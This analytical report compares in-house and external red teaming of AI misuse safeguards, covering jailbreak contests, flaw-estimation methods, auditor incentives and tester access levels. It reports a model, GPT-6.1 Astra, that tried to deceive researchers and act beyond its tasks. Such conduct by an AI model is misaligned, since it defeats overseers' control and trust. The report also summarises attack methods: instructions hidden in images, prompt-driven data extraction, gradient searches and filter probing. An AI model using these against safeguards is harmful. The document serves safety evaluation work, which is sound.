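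| Exercise | Who attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | 183 active participants | Over 3,000 hours in two months | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 participants | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | Four passed all levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Contest on hidden instructions | 464 participants | 271,588 chats with 13 models | 8,648 successful attacks |
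| Anthropic's newer classifiers, 2026 | Red-teamers | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk flaw, no universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 cyber safeguards, 2026 | UK AISI experts | Six hours of expert work | One universal jailbreak |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard, July 2026 | Automated toolkit | Several hundred thousand prompts | Two models broken for under $300 each, two not broken |

The exercises in these rows aren't comparable, because their targets, rules and definitions of success differ. None gave an in-house team and an outside team the same hours and access, so none directly measures how much outsiders add.

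Anthropic's bounty and public challenge show how much depends on the number of testers and the time they have. The bounty offered up to $15,000 for one attack that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody won. The prototype was unusually strict, though, and refused many harmless questions as well. The public challenge had eight questions. Nobody got through them all in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If Anthropic had stopped on the fifth day, it would have reported that nobody had succeeded. Anthropic notes that the challenge was also easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough and the company left its classifiers unchanged throughout.

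A large crowd is more likely than a small team to include one of the few people who can defeat a safeguard. Four of 339 participants cleared every level, so ten people picked at random from that group would have had about an 11% chance of including one of the four. The true odds may be lower, because Anthropic also gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first level, which suggests that its count leaves out everyone who failed there. Ten employees who know the system might do far better than ten random volunteers. But no developer can keep hundreds of people with different habits attacking one safeguard, and a public challenge can attract them for $55,000 in prizes.

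A developer also can't assume that a more capable model will be better protected. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in spring 2025 that tested agents built on 22 models, some unreleased. UK AISI later compared data from the contest with the models' scores on a general science benchmark and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Testers therefore have to attack each model to learn how well its safeguards work.

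Automation is the most serious challenge to this premise, because if software can try millions of attacks, a developer may not need a crowd of testers. While working on GPT-5.6, OpenAI used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks and strengthened its defences against them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran new rounds with its latest internal attackers. The largest companies have more computing power than any outside tester, so their advantage in automated red teaming may grow.

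External testers can also automate their attacks, however. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI found that adding jailbreaking expertise to its toolkit increased the number of universal jailbreaks roughly tenfold for some models. So human skill still mattered in 2026 even when the attacks were automated, and a second group with its own software will probably try attacks that the first group's software does not. OpenAI cites both internal and external jailbreak tests as evidence that Astra is robust.

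### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Results from two teams can also suggest how many flaws both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count how many marked fish are in the next. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose an in-house team finds 12 flaws. An outside team that hasn't seen the list finds 10, and 4 flaws appear on both lists. The outside team has found 4 of the first team's 12 flaws, or a third. If it also found a third of all the flaws that exist, then its 10 are a third of the total:

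12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, which leaves about 12 of the 30 unseen.

This calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is untrue of AI safeguards. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest with 217 active players, of whom about 98% solved the first task and about 34% solved the last. In Anthropic's public challenge, 339 people solved the first level and 4 solved the eighth. When some flaws are easy for everyone, both teams find them, which raises the number of shared flaws. The formula divides by that number, so its estimate of the total is too low.

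The error can be large. Suppose any competent tester would find 3 of the 4 shared flaws in the first hour. Excluding those, the teams found 9 and 7 harder flaws, with 1 in common. The formula then gives 9 × 7 / 1 = 63 harder flaws, or 66 with the 3 easy ones, so about 48 remain unseen instead of 12. An estimate based on a single shared flaw is very unreliable, but it shows that the figure of 30 could be far too low.

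Two groups of employees who trained together and use the same tools will tend to find the same flaws, and their employer may wrongly conclude that few are left. An outside team with a different background gives a fairer estimate, which is a reason to use one even if it finds no more flaws than a second in-house team would. But if one team tests only biology and the other only cyber attacks, their findings will barely overlap and the estimated total will be too high. Estimating from overlap also counts a trivial flaw the same as a catastrophic one. It is useful as a rough warning if both teams test the same areas and neither sees the other's list until the end.

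### Insiders' motives

Developers sometimes release models with flaws that they could have found. In FAR.AI's tests, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, and some successful attacks used components that anyone could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes. The developer may have missed such weaknesses, or may have known about them and released the model anyway. An outsider usually can't tell which.

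Employees have reasons to test their company's product too leniently, because reporting a serious flaw a week before launch creates work for colleagues and may delay the release. There is little direct evidence of how often this affects AI red teams. The best evidence on testers' incentives comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to randomly select about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years these plants had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned by lot and paid from a central fund. In the first year the researchers paid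 a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit. Other plants were paying about 24,000. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year the researchers also paid more to auditors whose readings matched the repeat visits.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, while repeat measurements showed that 59% were over the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. The effect remained when the researchers compared the same audit firms under both systems, so it was not simply due to more honest firms. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

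The auditors in both groups were outsiders, so the experiment can't show that outsiders are more honest than employees. Being external did not stop auditors from misreporting when the factory was their customer, and external red teams that a developer chooses and pays may have the same problem. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat checks or bonuses.

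There are other reasons for caution in applying the result to AI. A second auditor can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second red team can easily rerun a jailbreak that the first one reported, but to check a report of no jailbreaks it has to repeat the whole search. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, and about 10% of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the study. Few AI red teams report to anyone with comparable power. Many Gujarat auditors also charged less than the measurements cost, which suggests that they skipped some, and nobody has shown anything similar among AI testers. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

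The same mechanism probably applies to AI red teaming, because contractors there also depend on repeat business, and a tester can please a client by searching less thoroughly as well as by lying. In an AI version of the Gujarat reform, developers would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign the red teams, and a second team would repeat part of the work. Bounties are a simpler way to change the incentive, since participants earn nothing unless they report something.

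An in-house team reports to its own employer, so it also has little reason to warn other companies whose models may be open to the same attack. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that flaw reporting for AI systems lags far behind practice in software security. It recommends standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone it may affect. These measures would mainly help people who find flaws in products already in use, so they would add to testing before release without replacing it.

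A developer does have strong reasons to find flaws before criminals do, because a disaster involving its model could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. But it would suffer only part of the harm from, say, a biological attack, so its self-interest will justify less testing than the public would want. Outsiders have interests too, such as publicity or a head start on their next research paper, but these mostly push them to report too much. Overreporting is easier to correct than an employee's silence about a flaw, because the developer can rerun a claimed jailbreak to see whether it works.

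### Whether the public should believe the results

Most people who read a safety report can't repeat the tests, so they have to consider who did them. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI write that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises the external red teaming of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent for making the product's abilities and limits more transparent. Both are opinions, one of them from the developer itself, and neither source measures whether the public believes outside testers more.

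FAR.AI gives a more practical reason. Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which can show that they improved but not whether they are good. An outside group can test several companies' models in the same way. When FAR.AI did so, the estimated cost of breaking a model ranged from $58 for the weakest to more than $14,000 for the two strongest. Readers would have reason to distrust such a ranking if one of the ranked companies had produced it.

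Often, though, the public hears about outside tests only from the developer. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI changed them, but a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied prevented UK AISI from checking the final setup. OpenAI says this setup blocked every verified high-severity attack from its other external testing campaigns. Readers therefore depend largely on OpenAI's account of whether the final repair worked.

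Some developers publish even less about their outside testers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, gives one developer 10% for open-ended red teaming by third parties. The company praised its "strong network" of internal and external red teamers but did not clearly commit to a process for finding new kinds of risk. The assessment recommends that it describe the external team's methods and expertise. There are no settled standards for judging such companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessments should work, what they should cover, or how to disclose and act on the results.

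Open contests avoid some of these problems because many people outside the company see what happens. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot exercise, supported by NIST, that any adult living in the United States could try to enter and in which 457 people enrolled. The security company Gray Swan ran its contest on hidden instructions six times between late 2025 and August 2026, in partnership with the UK and US government institutes and major developers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Some of these events are not fully independent either, because developers help pay for them, but a company would find it hard to hide a bad result from hundreds of participants.

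Secrecy is greater where the possible harm is worse. There are good reasons not to publish a working attack, but the non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's biological bounty also covers the fact that somebody found one. Outside testers can make such results more credible only if they can say at least whether the safeguards held, which depends on who controls publication.

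## The argument for in-house teams

The software trade association BSA (2024) made one of the fullest public cases for in-house red teams in its 6 September 2024 comment on the July draft of AI 800-1. It argued that model development is sensitive and that opening a model to third parties can create new vulnerabilities. BSA said that knowledgeable in-house teams do reliable work, and that outside experts help with some risks, such as biological weapons, but may not be needed for others. It also said that red teaming is expensive, especially for small firms, and that companies struggle to compare their results because the methods are not standardised.

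BSA asked the U.S. AI Safety Institute to recognise in its guidance that in-house red teaming is reliable, and to say that developers can assess possible misuse internally when they plan a model. It did not ask the institute to rule out outside testers, but if the guidance still advised consulting outside experts at that stage, BSA wanted it to mention the risks of doing so.

BSA listed more than 40 members, most of them better known for business software than for training advanced models. The list included Microsoft and OpenAI, although OpenAI has used external red teams since 2022 and pays outside assessors. In February 2024, before OpenAI was on the list, BSA (2024) told NIST that policy should accept internal testing because red teaming can involve confidential information. In May, BSA (2024) also asked NIST to revise its advice on independent audits in a different document. The September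 comment therefore looks like a long-held position of the software industry, and it is weak evidence of how any one member tests its models.

Whether outside access creates vulnerabilities depends on what testers learn and what they could leak, not on who tests better. But this objection to outside access still relies on in-house teams being good. BSA wrote that internal testing "can achieve the same objective" without the risks of outside access. If employees would miss a threat that an outsider would spot, keeping outsiders away also carries a risk.

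### Microsoft's record

BSA gave no evidence that in-house teams are reliable. The most detailed public account of such a team comes from Microsoft, which officially set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. That is nearly two operations a month, a pace that would be hard to match if each one needed a new contract.

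Microsoft's team eventually had too much work to test manually, so it built PyRIT, a tool that rewrites prompts, runs known attack strategies and scores the answers. Because a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth, the team uses automation to repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work. Microsoft has published the tool, so outside testers can use it too.

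Microsoft used what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles for Phi-3, a family of language models. The red team attacks the model, the developers fix what it finds, and the cycle repeats until the model resists a wide range of attacks. The repetition matters because a fix can introduce a new weakness. The red team only finds problems, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. This division gives the testers some distance from the people whose work they criticise, although they share an employer. ITI (2024), a trade group for technology companies, similarly told NIST that companies could staff AI red teams with employees from outside the development team.

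An in-house team can also examine the software around a model. In one operation, Microsoft's testers found that a video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could have reached the company's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. In another, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. It then used hidden instructions to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

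These examples don't show that the testers needed inside knowledge. Four of the report's five case studies start with ordinary API access to the model, and the fifth, the video case, starts with a scan of the product's services. A skilled outsider could have started the same way. The employees' clearer advantages were permission to attack and colleagues whose job was to fix whatever they found.

The report also can't show what Microsoft's team missed. No outside team tested the same products, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not count the flaws that the team found or those discovered later. Their account is good evidence that an in-house team can find many real problems and get them fixed, but much weaker evidence that a product is safe when the team finds nothing. A developer relies on the second claim if it releases a model because its own testers failed to break it. OpenAI, for example,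 had tested ChatGPT Agent before launch, but CAISI still found two serious flaws in it.

### Which risks employees can assess

Microsoft's experience partly supports BSA's claim that internal teams can assess many risks without outside experts. In one operation, a model that accepts text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers put the instructions inside an image. In another, the team jailbroke a language model, gave it advice on persuasion and connected it to speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation with its victim. Neither attack required a scientist, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.

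Judging an answer can require much more expertise than obtaining it. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that only subject experts can accurately evaluate answers in highly specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their team relied on such experts in several operations.

This list of exceptions is longer than BSA's single example, and it includes cybersecurity, one of the main areas of misuse. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say whether the experts were outsiders. Microsoft employs many security specialists, so its red team may only have had to ask a colleague. A small company that trains a model with the same abilities might have no such colleague. So whether a risk calls for outsiders depends on the developer's staff as well as on the subject.

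Language raises a similar problem. Microsoft's team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The developers did the later stage of training, including safety training, only in English, but the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this needs more study in languages with less training data. They also ask whether open-source projects could bring in red-teamers from many backgrounds, which suggests that even a large in-house team sees a use for outsiders here.

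ITI gave a different reason for using employees, writing in February 2024 that there was not yet a "mature cadre" of AI red-teamers who could do external testing. That worry was reasonable then but is much weaker now, because government institutes have since broken the safeguards of leading models and open contests have attracted hundreds of participants. The shortage was never a clear argument for in-house teams, since companies were drawing on the same small pool of people. ITI also warned that companies could not simply hand the job to their existing cybersecurity red teams.

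### Cost and comparability

BSA argued that small firms may be unable to afford red teaming and that some systems pose too little risk to justify the cost. The second point fits the institute's advice to begin with simple capability tests. But both points count against internal as well as external red teaming.

For small firms, cost may even favour outsiders. A company pays its own red team's salaries all year, whether or not it has a model to test, while contractors charge for each job. Suppose, with invented figures, that four in-house red-teamers cost $1.6 million a year and that an outside exercise costs $200,000, including the time employees spend on it. The two options cost the same at eight exercises a year:

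1,600,000 / 200,000 = 8

Microsoft's team was running about 20 operations a year, so at these prices an in-house team would be much cheaper than contractors. A start-up that releases one model a year would spend eight times as much on a permanent team as on a single outside exercise. It could instead ask its engineers to attack the model in their spare time, which costs very little, but few of them will be experienced attackers and some will be testing their own work.

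Developers can easily underestimate how much time their employees spend supporting outside testers. Employees have to set up accounts, explain the system, answer questions and check the results. Checking an ordinary jailbreak is quick, because an employee can rerun the prompt. Checking takes much longer when outsiders retrain a model to see whether it becomes dangerous, or give it a task that lasts for days. If the model then performs badly, the developer has to work out whether it lacks the ability or the testers made a mistake. In-house testers make mistakes too, but they can ask a nearby colleague for help.

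BSA is right that companies often use different techniques for the same threat, and apply even common techniques differently. SIIA had similar doubts about how well anyone could measure misuse risk, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list standardisation among their open questions. But the lack of standards is a poor reason to prefer in-house teams. If each company tests only its own models in its own way, nobody can compare the results. An outside group can at least apply one method to several companies' models, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard.

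The lack of standards is a better reason to keep official advice flexible. ITI urged NIST not to lock organisations into one set of practices prematurely, since AI red teaming was changing fast and some of it might become automated. ITI was right about automation. The same reasoning counts equally against a rule that every red team must be external and a rule that in-house testing is always enough.

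### Speed and early versions

The clearest practical advantage of in-house teams is timing. Employees can attack an unfinished model the day it is ready to test, without waiting for a contract or for permission to send it outside the company. They can find a weakness while there is still time to change the training.

In-house teams can also test again after every change. A developer may adjust its filters several times in the last weeks before a launch, and each adjustment makes earlier results less informative. BSA wrote in February 2024 that red teaming is not necessarily a "one and done" exercise. An outside team can fall behind these changes. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, a configuration problem kept it from checking OpenAI's final setup. Employees with direct access to the system could probably have corrected the configuration and repeated the attack.

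Much of this advantage depends on how a developer treats its outside testers. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test its next frontier models, in addition to its existing work with contractors and government institutes. UK AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards early, while they were still prototypes. A standing contract removes most of the delay in bringing in testers, and a developer can leave a test environment running between visits.

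Outsiders are unlikely to test every version of a model that changes weekly for six months. A developer can use employees for the constant retesting and bring in outsiders at a few important points, including one close to the final version. Employees can then add the outsiders' successful attacks to the tests they rerun after each change.

Outsiders can also check in-house work without repeating it. Where it is impractical for a third party to run a test, OpenAI has asked external assessors to review its methods and evidence instead. The company says the assessors found gaps relevant to its decision, which it then addressed. Such a review requires much less access and time than a full test, and it can expose a badly designed experiment or a conclusion that the data don't support. But reviewers who don't attack the model themselves will rarely discover a jailbreak that the employees never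 thought of.

### When testing meets a launch date

In-house testers can work quickly, but their employer decides how long they get. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate recent models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts those few days with the six months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4. Better tools might explain part of the difference, but people involved complained that testing was less thorough and had too few resources.

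The short deadline affected both employees and outsiders, so hiring an external team does not prevent a rushed test. An outside team can refuse the job, or tell readers how little time it had, if its contract allows. An employee has fewer ways to object and may have to resign before speaking freely.

David Robinson helped to draft OpenAI's policy on severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its major launches. In October 2026 he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He also criticised its reliance on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Few people were better placed than Robinson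 to see how test results reached the public, but his essay is one person's judgment of a whole company, and The Express Tribune mentions no particular misuse test that OpenAI cut short.

Managers can also overrule good in-house work. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models, the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework is not evidence that leadership has ever rejected a recommendation. Leaders can ignore an outsider's advice just as easily, but an outsider who is free to publish can make the disagreement public, while a rejected internal recommendation may stay inside the company.

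In-house testing can also stop a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The model had been expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, so stopping the launch probably had a commercial cost.

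However, this was an alignment failure, and the incentives differ for misuse. Customers would soon complain about an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. A model that helped a criminal defraud strangers could still satisfy almost everyone who paid for it. The Astra decision shows that a company will sometimes act on bad news from its own testers, but it is weaker evidence that a company will do so when the harm falls mainly on third parties.

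A developer that frequently releases models therefore has good reason to keep a strong in-house team, with enough time to test and the authority to delay a launch. That team can do most of the testing for scams, common jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws. It is not enough when nobody on the staff can judge a risk, or when a risk is so grave that one team's failure to find a flaw is too little evidence to justify releasing the model.

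## What design details are and what each lets a tester find

Design details are the non-public facts about how the developer built, trained, configured and tested a model and its safeguards. Outside testers usually lack these details, such as the exact score at which a filter blocks a request or the list of subjects the developer removed from the training data.

A developer can also let testers do more with a model, such as switch off a filter, without telling them anything about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it and testing time as separate choices. Access and information cannot fully replace each other. Even with a complete description of the training data, a tester who can only type prompts will struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden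 trigger that makes a model misbehave. And a tester who can see every number inside a model may not know that the finished product adds another filter.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, testers send inputs and see outputs. Under Charnock and colleagues' definition, they may also get checkpoints saved during training, a helpful-only model, a switch that turns the filters off, and the model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. The chain of thought can show that the model worked out the answer and then withheld it. The main weakness of black-box testing is that nobody can try every possible input, so the result depends heavily on how well the testers write prompts.

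Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or some ability to change the model. Testers may see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token, or classifier responses, which show how each filter classified a question and its answer. They may also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompting missed, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. It is especially useful when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model.

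White-box access lets testers see and change everything. They can read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output. With gradients, a tester can search systematically for an input that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The tester can also run a filter separately from the model it protects. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of models with published weights in which white-box methods exposed harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

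Other writers define the access categories differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts the chain of thought as grey-box access, and puts helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning in a fourth category, "outside-the-box", with source code and internal documents. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the defence think tank RUSI, includes training data and development documents in white-box access. So a reader who learns only that a test was "black-box" can't tell whether the testers had a helpful-only model, which greatly affects what the result means. A published result should therefore list what the testers could do.

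Testers also need to know which model they are testing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, some providers switch to a weaker version without telling evaluators when their servers are overloaded, or update the model halfway through a test. A tester who doesn't know this may report that a model is less capable than it is.

### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer could share into four kinds, each with three degrees of disclosure. The table lists the main items.

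| Kind | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources excluded; dual-use topics included; intended behaviour; subjects covered in safety training | Share of dual-use material, by language and medium; estimate of how much got past the filters | Full breakdown of the data; how the developer selected or generated it; controlled searches of the dataset |
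| Deployment configuration | System prompt; tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data access; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent, including how it screens outside material |
| Internal test results | Statements about the results, including any that conflict with the testers' own | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Full reports, red-team transcripts and analyses of how well safeguards work |
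| Safety measures | List of safeguards, known weaknesses and types of incident tracked | Design and error rates of filters and monitors; how refusals work | The filters themselves; data used for safety training; rules for employees' access |

Information about training data helps testers decide where to look. If a developer excluded a dual-use topic (one with both harmless and harmful uses, such as virology) and the model still answers questions about it well, the exclusion didn't work as intended. Figures by language can show that a data filter worked in English but let through much more in another language, which testers should then try. Only a search of the dataset can settle whether the model was trained on the test questions. Without one, an outside team has to rely on what the developer says. In its January 2025 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to avoid overlap between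 training data and test questions and to measure any that remains.

A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's first message. If it forbids a topic, the model may decline questions it could answer, and a tester who hasn't read the prompt may wrongly conclude that it can't answer them. Sampling settings control how much randomness goes into each answer, so testers need them to reproduce the product's behaviour. Testers also need details of the agent software, because the same model can perform much better when a good program splits its task into steps. An outside team that builds a worse program will underestimate what the product can do.

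Developers can share their own test results in as little as one sentence. For example, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal ones. Such a statement would alert testers if the results conflicted, but it doesn't let them judge how good the developer's tests were. Sample sizes help with that. If an attack failed in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it failed in all of 2,000 attempts, the limit is about 0.15%. Transcripts are more useful still, because only they show whether the attempts were any good. Full reports can also reveal that a developer underestimated a dangerous ability by measuring it with the safeguards switched on.

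A team given only a list of safeguards can at least avoid overlooking one. Error rates show which safeguard misses the most, which helps the team decide where to spend its time. Testers who have the filter itself and its training examples can check whether it recognises a danger in general or only the phrasings the developer thought of. The degrees of disclosure are hard to separate. Charnock and colleagues classify the thresholds at which filters act as "substantial" disclosure in one place and "comprehensive" disclosure in another.

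### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below it. They tie the levels to wording in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and assume at least 20 working days of testing at every level.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
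| AL1 | Black-box, with a helpful-only version, chain of thought and filter switches | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, design and performance of filters | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds tool and sampling settings and detailed test methods | A large jump in capability |
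| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom training methods and the filters themselves | Adds contents of the training data, full test reports, filter thresholds and safety-training data | A step change in capability, where the release depends on the test |

Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", but it includes the design and performance of the filters, which they elsewhere class as substantial. This exception is sensible for misuse testing, because a team attacking safeguards needs to know about them even when it doesn't need a breakdown of the training data.

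They think companies could offer AL2 today without serious security risks. They based the levels on public accounts of what evaluators receive, and acknowledge that private practice may differ. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month, reports that outside evaluators rarely or never get the chain of thought, or even basic documents on training and deployment. If so, most outside tests at the time did not meet even AL1.

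### One unanswered question at three levels

The baking contest example, with its secret winning recipe, shows what each level adds. A tester who asks the finished product for the recipe gets a paragraph of general advice about sponge cakes.

The model may be unable to work out the recipe. It may be able to, but have been trained to deflect the question. Or it may have written out the recipe, and a filter replaced the reply. Each explanation implies a different risk. If the model can't work out the recipe, no jailbreak will get it. If the model is refusing, the recipe is safe only until somebody finds a phrasing that gets around the refusal. If a filter replaced the reply, a thief who copied the model and ran it without the filter would get the recipe at once.

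At AL1, the tester first reads the system prompt to check that it doesn't forbid questions about the contest. The normal model with its filters on has already failed to give the recipe, so the tester then asks the same question of the normal model with its filters off and of the helpful-only model with the filters on and off. Each of these three combinations needs many attempts.

| Normal model, filters off | Helpful-only model, filters off | Helpful-only model, filters on | Likely explanation |
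|---|---|---|---|
| No recipe | No recipe | No recipe | The model lacks the knowledge |
| No recipe | Recipe | Recipe | The model refuses, and the filters would miss the recipe |
| Recipe | Recipe | No recipe | A filter blocks the recipe |
| No recipe | Recipe | No recipe | The model refuses, and a filter would also block the recipe |

Without the helpful-only model, a tester could not tell whether the normal model was refusing to give a recipe or lacked the information, because even with the filters off it gives no recipe in either case.

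At AL2, classifier responses show which filter acted. If the filter that screens questions let this one through and the filter that screens answers blocked the reply, the model must have written something that looked like a recipe, and the developer knows which safeguard stopped it. If neither filter acted, the sponge-cake advice came from the model itself.

AL2 also helps if even the helpful-only model fails. That result shows only that the model did not produce the recipe in response to these prompts. The tester can fine-tune it on recipes that bakers have reconstructed from photographs of other cakes, then ask again. Log-probabilities can reveal partial knowledge. Suppose the secret ingredient is cardamom, and the model gives "cardamom" a 2% chance of being the next word when asked to name the spice. A tester who sampled 20 answers would miss it about two times in three:

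0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

Log-probabilities show the tester the 2% in a single query. To interpret it, the tester asks the same question about cakes without cardamom. If the model gives 2% for those too, it is guessing. The method works best for short answers, because a whole recipe can be worded in many ways, each with its own tiny probability.

At AL3, the tester can search the training data for the judges' notes, which describe the cake's flavour. The tester can also check the model's activations for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. If a pattern in the activations distinguishes the right ingredients from wrong ones, the model may contain information that it leaves out of its answers. The tester can run thousands of reworded recipes through the answer filter alone to find which ones it misses. If the notes are absent from the data, and neither fine-tuning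 nor the activations reveal any sign of the recipe, the developer has good evidence that the model doesn't contain it. That conclusion covers only the model as tested, and a user who pasted the judges' notes into the chat might still get a good copy of the cake.

### What the team should know at a minimum

Both drafts from the U.S. AI Safety Institute advise that a red team should know at least as much as an attacker would, which is in effect an attacker-parity rule.

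The reasoning behind it is simple. A developer wants to infer from a red team's failure that attackers would fail as well. The inference is unsound if attackers know something useful that the team did not. Extra information seldom makes an attack harder, since a team can ignore whatever doesn't help. For people with equal skill and time, the chance of success should therefore follow this order:

chance with less than an attacker knows ≤ chance with what an attacker knows ≤ chance with full details

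A team that knows too little will tend to understate the risk, though one that knows everything may overstate it. Overstating the risk may cause the developer unnecessary work or a delay, but understating it can lead to the release of a model that criminals can easily misuse. The developer can also correct an overestimate more easily, by asking the team to repeat its successful attacks using only what an outsider would know.

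A red team usually has much less time than an attacker, so it will tend to find less if it has only the attacker's knowledge. The team should therefore know at least as much as an attacker would, and a good test will often give it more. But extra information is of little use if the team has no time to read it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a short test reduces the value of detailed disclosure.

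Attackers also share methods, so parity covers more than facts about a particular model. In September 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, asked the institute to encourage developers to teach red teams the common ways of getting around safeguards (CDT, 2024). The group also asked for subject experts on the teams and tests in realistic conditions. The teaching matters most for those experts, because a virologist who has never seen a jailbreak knows less about attacking a chatbot than an amateur who follows jailbreaking forums. The January 2025 draft has no separate recommendation on such teaching, though a developer could reasonably read the attacker-parity rule as including it.

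In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend a stricter standard, under which evaluators working inside a company can see whatever employees doing similar risk assessments can see. The company would also grant requests for more information by default and explain any refusal. Their proposal concerns companies' own use of AI, where the evaluator has to judge internal systems that no outside attacker sees. Giving testers the same access as employees is harder to justify as a general rule for misuse, because some of what employees know would never help a criminal.

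### Secrets that may not last

The attacker-parity rule is unclear when a detail is secret today but someone might leak it, or attackers might infer it, next month. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used log-probabilities to work out unpublished facts about a model's size and architecture. People can also learn a good deal about a filter by noting which requests it blocks.

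The U.S. AI Safety Institute's July 2024 advice on how long results hold supports giving testers such a detail even if attackers don't have it yet, which on a narrow reading would be grounds for withholding it. If a result is supposed to hold for a year, the relevant attacker knows whatever becomes public during that year.

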